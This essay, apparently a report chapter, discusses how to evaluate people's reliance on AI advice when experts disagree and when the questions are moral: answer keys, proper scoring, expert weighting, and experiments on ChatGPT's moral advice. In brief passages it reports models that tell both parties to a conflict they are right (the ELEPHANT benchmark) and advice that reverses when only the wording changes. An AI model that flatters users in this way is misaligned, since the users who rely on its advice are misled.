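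Goals can still enter through the choice of what to forecast. An advisor that reports only traffic and revenue, even accurately, leaves out the night-shift workers. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that AI can make analysis cheaper without settling whose objectives define it. The decision-maker should therefore list the outcomes she cares about before she sees any advice, and the advisor should forecast each one with a range. Hill adds that such qualifications can disappear as an analysis passes from one person to the next. If a briefing turns "between 2% and 25%" into "15%", the official who reads it may seem to over-rely on the advisor even though she never saw the range. The evaluator should therefore keep both the briefing and the original advice.

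## Questions on which experts disagree

An evaluator who has no outcomes or trial results can ask a panel of experts for the answer key, but the experts may disagree. Suppose a finance ministry wants to know whether a higher minimum wage would noticeably reduce employment, and six of ten economists say yes while four say no. An analyst first answers no, then switches to yes on the advice of an AI. Whether she relied on the AI appropriately depends on why the economists disagree.

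### Mistakes, unclear questions and principled disagreement

Some of the economists may simply be mistaken, for instance because they misremember a study. The question may also be unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous questions, which leave out context the reader needs, from vague ones, which use a poorly defined concept. The ministry's question is ambiguous because it doesn't give the size of the increase, and vague because "noticeably" could mean 1% of jobs or 5%. Finally, the disagreement may be principled. Economists who know the same studies and read the question the same way may still differ over whether to trust a comparison of neighbouring regions more than a model of the whole economy.

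To find out why experts disagree, an evaluator can first show them the facts their colleagues cited and ask again, which should change the minds of those who had made a mistake. She can then replace vague wording in the question, such as "noticeably", with something precise, such as "by more than 2%", and ask once more. If the experts still disagree, their disagreement is probably principled, and the answer key should keep both answers.

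Experts' written reasons help explain why estimates differ. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had panels of language models repeat studies in which human experts had estimated risks. In a study of ransomware, the models' estimates differed systematically from the humans'. The models' reasoning showed that one question was unclear about which conditions to assume, and a reworded version produced consistent estimates. Without the reasons, the gap would have looked like a mistake by one of the panels.

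### What a majority key does

Evaluators usually treat the majority's answer as correct. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a simple model in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* to show how this limits experts' own scores when experts disagree. If 60% of experts give the majority answer to each question, another expert from the same profession has a 60% chance of matching it, and so will score about 60% on a set of such questions. Tossing a coin would score 50%. The expert's chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% of experts agreed on each question, that chance would be 99%.

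Data on chest X-rays fit the model well. Five radiologists' answers served as the key, and three others were scored against it. The three averaged 95% accuracy when at least four of the five agreed, but 63% when the five split three to two. Asking one more doctor to break ties wouldn't solve the problem, because a different doctor might have decided the other way.

An answer key set by majority vote also hides differences between good and bad advisors. Elangovan and colleagues scored one task, spotting medical devices on the X-rays, with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. Where the panel agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98, more than 0.22 above two leading AI models. Where the panel split, the radiologists scored 0.72, slightly below the models' average of 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of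 agreement.

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models with panels of leading economists on 885 questions. The best model matched the economists' most common answer 65% of the time. Match rates were lower on questions from after 2019, but most of the decline disappeared once Gürdal and Torul allowed for how divided and uncertain the economists were. They conclude that the models fail on contested questions. However, an economist from the same panel would also match the most common answer less often on those questions, so the decline alone doesn't show that the models are worse than economists. The models' confidence is more worrying, because it averaged 7.5 out of 10 while the economists' averaged 5.8. Gürdal and Torul caution that their measure does not separate agreeing with the dominant view from being correct.

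### Scoring against individual votes

If the advisor gives a probability, the evaluator can score it against each expert's vote and average the scores. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) when 60% of the panel says yes.

| Advisor's probability of yes | Score against the majority answer | Average score against individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
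| 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The majority key rewards overconfidence because it treats a 60% vote as a certainty. The advisor scores best against individual votes by saying 0.6, because the Brier score is proper. A person who moves from 0.6 to 1.0 on the advisor's word improves by 0.16 under the majority key but gets worse by 0.16 against the votes. Training has the same problem. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing people's votes to a single label forces models to express false confidence about ambiguous cases.

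Scoring an advisor against a panel's votes rewards it for predicting the panel, even when the panel is wrong. Suppose 60% of the panel votes yes, but the true answer is no. An advisor with better evidence than the panel gives yes a probability of 0.1, and another gives it 0.6. Against the votes, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. Against the truth, they would score 0.01 and 0.36. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes matching the distribution of human answers from making good decisions.

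The better method depends on the kind of question. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), some voting rules assume that a correct answer exists and try to find it, while keeping the whole distribution of answers suits subjective questions on which people can legitimately disagree. The effect of a minimum wage is a matter of fact, even if nobody can observe it. The ministry can therefore use a score against the economists' votes to measure how well the advisor describes the profession's opinion, but not how accurate it is about employment.

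### Letting experts accept more than one answer

A six-to-four vote can hide how much the experts disagree. In one panel, the six who voted yes might accept only yes, and the four who voted no might accept only no. In another, five of the six who voted yes might consider no equally reasonable, so nine of the ten would accept no.

An evaluator whose experts don't have time to answer every question might extend the answer key with a judge system, a language model that rates answers in place of people. Evaluators usually choose a judge system by having people pick one rating per item and seeing which system agrees with them most. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with letting people mark every rating they considered reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judge systems chosen by the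 usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings.

The difference arises because people and models may break ties differently. If people who find both answers reasonable tend to pick yes, and a model that also accepts both tends to pick no, the model will appear wrong even though its assessment of the answers matches theirs.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier draft of the paper, illustrates how much this can matter. It measured how often two models would make the same decision as human raters about which online comments to block. The raters had labeled comments "very toxic", "toxic", or "not toxic or hard to say". If nobody who chose the last option would also have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% of them would have, the figures were 55% and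 84%. The recorded ratings are identical in both cases, so they can't show which model is better.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that asking people to choose one option reveals which answers they find acceptable only if the options cover every case, for example by including "both answers are reasonable". Adding such an option can also save experts' time. In the draft's simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options worked as well as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

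### Telling disagreement from ignorance

When an LLM judge predicts a 60–40 split among experts, it may have strong evidence that they are divided, or little evidence of their views at all. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two cases by treating the prediction as worth a certain number of expert votes, then adding the real votes. Lail uses past votes to determine how many the prediction is worth.

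Suppose the system predicts that 60% of experts will say yes, and the evaluator gives that prediction the weight of five votes. Before she collects any votes, her estimate of the yes share is 60% with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 6), or 20 percentage points. If she then collects 45 votes and 27 are yes, her estimate is still 60%, but the standard deviation falls to √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 51), or about 7 points. The next expert's vote is equally hard to predict in both cases, with a variance of 0.24. Uncertainty about the yes share accounts for 0.04 of that variance at first and about 0.005 after the 45 votes. The rest comes from disagreement among the experts, which collecting more votes won't reduce.

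Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice whose true odds were known. A language model read descriptions of the dice and predicted how they would fall. The method's estimates of the model's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with its actual errors and only 0.08 with how unpredictable the dice were. The model's stated confidence was useless as a guide to its errors. That confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the model had no information about a die and 0.4 when the only information was that the die was weighted, although the errors were almost the same.

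The second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of the pairs for extra labels. Choosing the pairs with the greatest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, choosing those with the fewest labels removed 14.3, and choosing those with the greatest total uncertainty removed 8.2. The first two methods did about equally well because the model was about equally unfamiliar with every pair, so the estimates of ignorance depended almost entirely on the number of labels. Until someone tests the ignorance estimates on more varied questions, an evaluator can simply send experts the questions with the fewest labels, rather than those with the most evenly split labels.

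### Weighting experts by their record

The methods described so far count every expert equally. In Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in a 1991 book, experts answer seed questions along with the questions of interest. The evaluator knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. Experts who score well on the seed questions get more weight on the questions of interest (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

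For each quantity, an expert usually gives three figures: one she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If her probabilities are right, 5% of true values should fall below her lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest. The model compares these shares with what happened on N seed questions by calculating

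T = 2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s ÷ p)

where p is the expected share in a range and s the actual share. It then converts T into a statistical accuracy score, the probability that an expert whose figures were right would get a T at least this large by chance. The table shows two experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| | Below 5% figure | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% figure | T | Statistical accuracy |
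|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Second expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The second expert was overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside her ranges. The model multiplies each expert's statistical accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Halving the width of an expert's ranges would roughly double her information score, which is far too little to offset a statistical accuracy score 400 times lower.

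The main evidence for the model comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). In each of 49 studies, the researchers used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 42 of the 49. The differences between experts were also much larger than those produced by randomly shuffling answers among panel members, so they seem to reflect lasting skill.

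The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. Its average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so an evaluator who worries most about overconfidence might reasonably choose equal weights. For single best estimates, much of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges. Averaging the experts' middle figures produced errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted panel's and 1.46 times as large as those of a panel that combined full ranges with equal weights. Weighting by performance therefore reduced error by only about 12% compared with weighting the full ranges equally.

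Other tests have been less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests removed one seed question at a time, which they say puts performance weights at a disadvantage. Cooke's early comparison, in which performance weights did better 44 of 45 times, was biased in their favour. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same questions to set and test the weights, and judged the result by the model's own score. The 49-study analysis used separate questions to test the weights but still relied on the model's own score. *Weighting and aggregating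 expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that performance weights can help but do not guarantee improvement.

Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the questions of interest, are neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard, and preferably concern future events. Studies usually have 10 to 15 seed questions. Clemen suggested that the model probably needs more than 10, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that each extra question takes more of the experts' time.

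As with forecast questions, adding seed questions that depend on the same events may achieve little, because one surprise can make a good expert wrong on all of them. In simulations by Calleo (2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*), a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. Calleo also estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

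Even well-chosen seed questions help only when experts disagree because some of them are often mistaken or overconfident. They can't clarify an unclear question. If the disagreement is principled, weighting experts by their scores may also give little or no weight to a reasonable view because the people who hold it did worse on other questions.

### Seed questions for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts Cooke's idea to panels of language models answering multiple-choice questions. It weights each model by its average log score on seed questions in the same subject. In the standard version, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers, so a model with a mean of 0.9 gets three times the weight of one with a mean of 0.3. Cooke's own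 score produces much larger differences in weight.

In Zheng and Zhang's tests with seven models of mixed quality, the weighted panel answered 87.8% of questions correctly on a difficult test, compared with 84.2% for a majority vote and 88.0% for the best single model. With three strong models, the choice of method made little difference. Weighting helped most when bad advisors outnumbered good ones. When five simulated advisors that were confidently wrong about economics joined three real models, the majority vote got 72% of the economics questions right and the weighted panel got 89%. However, all the questions had known answers, and the seed questions used to set the weights came from the same tests as the rest. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not carry over to questions unlike the seeds, which is a serious limitation for contested questions.

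Lorenz and Fritz used questions with known answers to check whole panels rather than to weight their members. In each panel, one model played five experts, who predicted how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For the two strongest models, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from simply predicting the average success rate of the other agents. But the panellists' ranges contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence, because the same model played every member. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls the calibration of such simulated experts an unresolved challenge. It adds that human expert groups disagree too, so even the human baseline is uncertain.

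### Measuring reliance against a divided panel

When a substantial part of an expert panel accepts an answer, the evaluator shouldn't count choosing it as an error. Suppose an analyst and her advisor initially disagreed on 100 two-option questions, and the experts marked every answer they found acceptable. The evaluator treats an answer as defensible if at least 30% of the experts accept it.

| Defensible answers | Questions | She switched | She held |
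|---|---|---|---|
| Only the advisor's | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Only her own | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 30 | 15 | 15 |

On the 70 questions with one defensible answer, her relative AI reliance is 40/50 = 0.80 and her relative self-reliance is 16/20 = 0.80. The evaluator reports the other 30 questions separately, without scoring her choices.

A majority key would cover all 100 questions. Suppose most experts favour the advisor's answer on 18 of the 30 contested questions and the analyst's on the other 12, and she switches to the advisor's answer on half of each group. Her relative AI reliance falls to 49/68 = 0.72 and her relative self-reliance to 22/32 = 0.69. Under the majority key, 29 of her final answers count as errors, but at least 30% of the experts accept 15 of those answers.

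The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the results, because a low enough threshold would make every answer defensible and rule out any finding of over-reliance. She should also report how many questions count as contested and repeat the analysis with other thresholds, such as 20% and 40%. A small panel can misclassify answers. If 40% of a profession accepts an answer, there is a 17% chance that fewer than three of ten randomly chosen experts will accept it, and the evaluator will wrongly treat it as indefensible. With 30 experts and a threshold of nine, the chance is 9%.

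People can become too confident about a contested question even if either answer is defensible. Suppose the panel splits 60–40 in favour of yes, and the analyst raises her probability of yes from 40% to 95% after hearing the advice. Her average Brier score against the votes worsens from 0.28 to 0.36, whereas stopping at 60% would have improved it to 0.24. This is a sign of over-reliance, unless the advisor gave her evidence that the panel lacked.

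As with rival estimates of an advisor's accuracy, the evaluator should report the results under each defensible answer key, such as the majority's answers, a key weighted by seed questions and one that allows several answers. In the example, the analyst switched for 72% of good advice and 31% of bad advice under the majority key, and for 80% and 20% under the key that allows several answers. Under both keys, she was much more likely to follow good advice than bad, and the evaluator can say so without deciding which experts are right.

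## Moral advice

Whether a minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but philosophers dispute whether moral questions have factual answers. An evaluator can't avoid this dispute entirely, because whether someone relied appropriately on moral advice depends on what would make the advice wrong.

The man in the earlier example asks whether to move his mother, who has dementia, into a care home against her wishes. He leans towards keeping her at home, but changes his mind after an AI advisor recommends the care home.

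### What would make the son's choice wrong

If there are moral facts, moving her is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, and the son can get the answer wrong, just as a forecaster can. The standard based on expected payoff then applies unchanged. If the evaluator can estimate how often the son and the advisor are each right on such questions, the evaluator can calculate the son's reliance loss and discrimination loss.

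Perhaps the right answer comes instead from the son's own considered values. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for an advisor that would start from the values a user states and work out what they imply. The same recommendation could then be right for him and wrong for another son in identical circumstances. The natural measure is later endorsement, which the evaluator checks by asking him some weeks after the decision whether he still stands by it.

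On a third view, moral answers come from a community, and a choice is right if he can justify it to the people it affects. The evaluator can have him write down his reasons and show them to his sister, his mother's carers and other families in the same position. The evaluator then counts how many accept the reasons as fair, including people who would have chosen differently. AI advice may do badly on this measure. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that language models blend so many sources that their advice lacks the force any particular community would consider adequate.

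*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Its advice could only approximate what that one ethicist would have said, and a patient with different values might reasonably ask why that ethicist's opinion should count.

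The measures can give different results for the same decision. Suppose the son still stands by the move three months later, but his sister, who had offered to share the care, can't accept that he never consulted her. He then passes the endorsement test but fails the justifiability test.

Still, one's view of ethics may matter less than it seems. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues in Pierson and Gibert's interview *Sarah McGrath* that most views leave room for some people to judge better than others. Constructivists, for example, hold that right answers result from a procedure of practical reasoning, and some people will carry out that procedure better than others. Relativists, who tie moral truth to a person's or a culture's values, try hard to explain why people argue about abortion as if it had a correct answer. Only a crude view that few philosophers now hold would make moral advice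 like cheering for a sports team, where nobody can pick the wrong team by mistake. The choice of view therefore mainly affects what the evaluator should measure.

### The dispute over moral deference

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with simply taking an advisor's word on a moral question, even if the advisor is right. McGrath gives the example of a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but has become a vegetarian because his wife told him it was immoral. Nobody would find it strange if he turned left at a junction because she has the better sense of direction.

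McGrath separates this from deference to someone who merely knows more facts. A student who accepts a historian's verdict on which Nazi was the worst is relying on the historian's knowledge of what each one did. AI advice usually mixes the two. If the advisor tells the son that people at his mother's stage of dementia often leave the stove on, he can take that on trust and still decide for himself what he owes her.

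Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". In her view, someone who accepts it may gain knowledge but not moral understanding, which means grasping why the claim is true. If p is the claim and q the reason for it, a person who understands why p can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p
- explain it in her own words
- conclude p when she learns q
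- reach the right conclusion in a similar but different case from the reasons that apply there
- supply q when she is told p
- supply the right reason when she is told the conclusion in a similar case

An advisor can tell someone p in a sentence, but people acquire these abilities by practice. Hills values them because they let a person judge new cases correctly and do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not because of what makes it right, so Hills thinks his action lacks moral worth.

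Hills allows exceptions for people whose own judgment is poor. One is Peter, a character in a 1999 paper by Karen Jones, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women he lives with when they call a man sexist, even when he can't see why. Hills concludes that relying on pure moral testimony usually falls short of the ideal but is sometimes acceptable.

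Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, goes further and argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. In one everyday example, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They have good reason to accept the friend's answer, because they would benefit from a yes and can't easily tell how much this biases them. Another reason to accept moral advice is that the adviser may have had more practice at recognising unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading an X-ray, where a doctor learns to tell disease from harmless blotches by seeing many pictures.

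Sliwa explains the disturbing examples differently. In one, Sam sees a drowning child, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child. Sliwa says the problem is that Sam needed to ask, but given his ignorance, it was better that he did. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, adds a moral argument for deferring: people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and sometimes the best way to do that is to follow a more reliable judge.

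Philosophers who accept the pessimistic conclusion disagree about why it is true. Robert Howell thinks deference harms a person's character, because a belief she takes from someone else may not connect with her feelings and other beliefs. Hills replies that such a belief may well connect with them, and that beliefs people reach by intuition can be just as isolated. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2023) defends a moderate pessimism but rejects the accounts based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy.

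Two other proposals bear more directly on AI. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the suspicion of moral deference to people usually regarding one another as moral equals, since deferring to an equal is odd on any subject. If so, the suspicion should fade when an advisor clearly has better judgment. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential. If that is right, Hills's criticism applies less to a chatbot that explains its advice and answers objections than to one that only issues a verdict.

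Much of the dispute depends on how much understanding is worth. Suppose the son decides rightly 60% of the time by himself and 80% of the time if he follows the advisor. Count a right decision as 1 point, plus u points if he understands why it is right. If he understands every decision he gets right by himself and none that he takes on trust, he averages 0.6 × (1 + u) points by deciding alone and 0.8 by deferring. Deciding alone is better only if u is greater than one third. With an advisor that is right 95% of the time, u would need to exceed about 0.58.

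The sum leaves out later decisions, in which understanding would help him again. It also treats the harms and benefits as if they fell on one person. The son gains the understanding, but his mother suffers much of the harm if he decides wrongly, which strengthens the case for deferring. An evaluator can avoid choosing a value for u by reporting decision quality and the user's understanding separately.

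### Finding a moral expert

Philosophers call the difficulty of identifying moral experts the credentials problem. Anyone can check a weather app by looking out of the window, but McGrath points out that nobody has an equally independent check on a moral expert. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give different answers to many questions, and an outsider can only choose between them using her own moral judgment. She will tend to pick an expert who shares her mistakes if that judgment is poor, and has less need of an expert if it is good.

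An adviser's qualifications don't establish that their moral advice is right. Singer proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath objects that an attentive undergraduate could meet these conditions, and that professors who meet them still contradict one another. Current language models arguably meet them too, but by McGrath's argument that is little evidence that their moral advice is right.

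McGrath's own suggestion is a personal track record. Someone who has often disagreed with a friend about moral questions, and has usually come to accept the friend's view after further reflection, experience or discussion, has some reason to think the friend is right about what they still disagree on. A user could keep the same kind of record for an AI advisor. McGrath also mentions that the consequences of living by a moral view can be evidence about it. For example, unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice. This evidence is weak for individual decisions, because doing right can make a person's life worse, as when a whistle-blower loses her job.

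The interviewers ask whether history could provide a track record on a larger scale. Jeremy Bentham took animal suffering seriously and John Stuart Mill supported women's rights long before most people did, and both were utilitarians. McGrath accepts that this counts in favour of utilitarianism, though a fair comparison would also need the records of rival schools. Such a record also relies on present moral opinion to judge past thinkers, so it can't reveal mistakes that people still make.

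### Experiments with AI moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice because of its arguments. Their 1,269 participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the share who then judged that pushing was right.

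| Source and form of advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Supporting the advice with arguments made no statistically detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing two bad options welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice and justify it afterwards.

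Participants gave no answer before reading the advice, so the switch fraction is unknown, but the random assignment still sets a lower limit on reliance. In the first row, the 43-point difference means at least 43% of participants would have agreed with whichever advice they read. If the dilemma has one right answer, one of the two versions would have led all of these participants to the wrong answer.

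That doesn't mean each of them was careless. ChatGPT gave both pieces of advice in December 2022 in reply to questions that differed only in wording, so its recommendation carried almost no information. Participants saw only one answer and couldn't know this. An experiment that told some of them about the reversal would show whether they rely on the advice less when they have a reason to.

Among people who followed advice that came with arguments, those advised by ChatGPT rated their advisor's moral authority lower than those advised by the moral advisor did (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they rated the identical advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The two groups may have differed to begin with, since the comparison included only people who followed the advice, but the result fits the idea that people justify a choice after making it.

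Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They assigned 165 people to four groups, and each person judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. One group had no outside influence. In another, six actors on a video call all gave the same scripted answer before or after the participant spoke. The other two groups heard recordings in a synthetic voice, which they believed was an AI system. The recordings gave either a bare answer or an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against common moral opinion.

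The group with human company scored 1.12 on the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity. The group that heard AI reasoning scored 1.23, and the group that heard bare AI answers scored 1.56. The difference between the first two was not significant. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard AI reasoning and 0.8% in the group that heard bare AI answers. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people merely went along with the human majority, but that the AI's reasoning changed their minds.

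The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With about 41 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference between AI reasoning and a human majority is roughly −0.19 to 0.40, so the difference could be larger than the effect of adding reasons (0.31). Matching spoken and written answers don't show persuasion, since someone who ignored the AI would also give the same answer twice. The paper is also inconsistent about what its index measures. It defines the index as distance from answers derived from the uninfluenced group, but treats a small distance as conformity to scripts the researchers wrote to contradict that group.

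If the finding holds, it could still be consistent with that of Krügel and colleagues. People may accept a verdict without reasons on a dilemma that already divides them, but want reasons before accepting an answer most people find wrong.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates an advisor's conclusion from its reasons. The researchers measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. In one dilemma, the user must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing a work presentation. For a participant who ranked care for others above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because being there shows care. A second also recommended the party, but because it would help the user's reputation. A third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

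When asked which advisor they would consult, participants chose the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite conclusion 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their conclusion 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their conclusion 29% of the time. This suggests that people want an advisor to challenge them in terms they accept. But the researchers inferred each participant's preferred conclusion from the questionnaire and never asked what they would do, so some participants may have chosen the "opposite" advisor because it recommended what they already wanted.

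The preference for that advisor disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. The share who refused to use any advisor rose from 12% when it would only give advice to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Participants with the clearest priorities among their values were especially reluctant to accept drafts. However, these are choices about whom to ask, and someone may consult an advisor often but seldom follow its advice.

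### Ratings against a professional ethicist

In a separate group of studies, people rate moral advice without knowing who wrote it. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults compare GPT-4's answers to moral questions with those of university students. The raters preferred GPT-4's answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the preference to the way the model writes.

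Later studies used a stronger comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than his. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and scored the model higher than Appiah on almost every quality except nuance.

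Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the effect of style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas that the column published after the model's release, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned his answers. Their 187 participants included laypeople, business students, academics and clergy. Usefulness ratings for Appiah's and GPT-4's advice differed by only 0.11 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.48. When participants had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The academics and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, too few to establish what experts prefer.

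In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% said they would rather ask a human expert than an AI. Among those who read advice from both and knew which was the human's, 53.2% preferred the human's. This fell to 46.3% when the researchers hid the sources. Many people seem reluctant to take moral advice from an AI until they have read some of it.

None of these ratings measures good reliance. The raters weren't facing the dilemmas, didn't record what they would have done without advice, and didn't have to act on the advice. They could also prefer one text to another when both recommended the same thing.

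A high rating also doesn't show that the advice is right. Suppose readers give 5.5 out of 7 both to a case for moving the son's mother and to an equally well-written case for keeping her at home. Two sons in identical circumstances could each read a different case, admire it and do opposite things. If the dilemma has one right answer, one son has made a mistake, but the ratings can't show which. Ratings do help predict whether people will accept an advisor, so an evaluator should worry more about unsound advice if people rate it highly.

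### Rewording the question

Evaluators who don't know the right answer to a moral question can still test whether an AI's advice changes when nothing morally relevant does. Forecasts can be checked for consistency in a similar way. ChatGPT failed this test on the bridge dilemma in 2022, although Krügel and colleagues note that later versions recognise the dilemma and decline to take sides.

Testing whether an advisor's recommendations change with wording can set an upper limit on its accuracy. Suppose an evaluator gives an advisor 100 two-option dilemmas, each in two wordings, and gets opposite recommendations on 30. If each dilemma has a right answer, exactly one of the two recommendations is right in each of those 30 cases, so the advisor's accuracy on them averages 50%. Even if it is right on the other 70, its overall accuracy can't exceed 85%. A user who does better than chance on the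 unstable questions should rely on her own judgment there. She can identify them by asking the advisor each question in two wordings.

A harder test is to present the same conflict from the other person's side. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites the ELEPHANT benchmark, on which models tended to tell both parties to a moral conflict that they were in the right. The son and his sister could each describe their disagreement to the same advisor. If it supports both his plan to move their mother and her plan to keep their mother at home, at least one of them has received bad advice.

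As with forecasts, consistent advice can still be wrong. An advisor that always tells people to respect a parent's wishes will give the same answer however the question is worded, even if the parent is in danger. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen in which each model took a consistent stance on everyday dilemmas but different models agreed little, so consistency can't show which model to follow.

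Deciding what is irrelevant is also partly a moral judgment. Replacing "my mother" with "my mother-in-law" seems irrelevant to someone who thinks only the old woman's welfare matters, but not to someone who thinks children have special duties to their parents. The evaluator should base her main measure on changes that no side considers relevant, such as the order of the options, and report results for other changes separately. She should also count refusals, since an advisor could avoid contradicting itself by refusing every question.

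### Stating and defending the reason

Hills's list of abilities can be used to test whether a user has understood the advice or only adopted it. The evaluator first asks the son, without access to the advisor, to explain in his own words why he should move his mother. The evaluator then asks what he should do if his mother still understood the risks of living at home, or if none of the staff spoke her language. Raters who don't know which advice he received judge whether his answers follow from the reason he gave, so they don't need to decide whether the answers are right.

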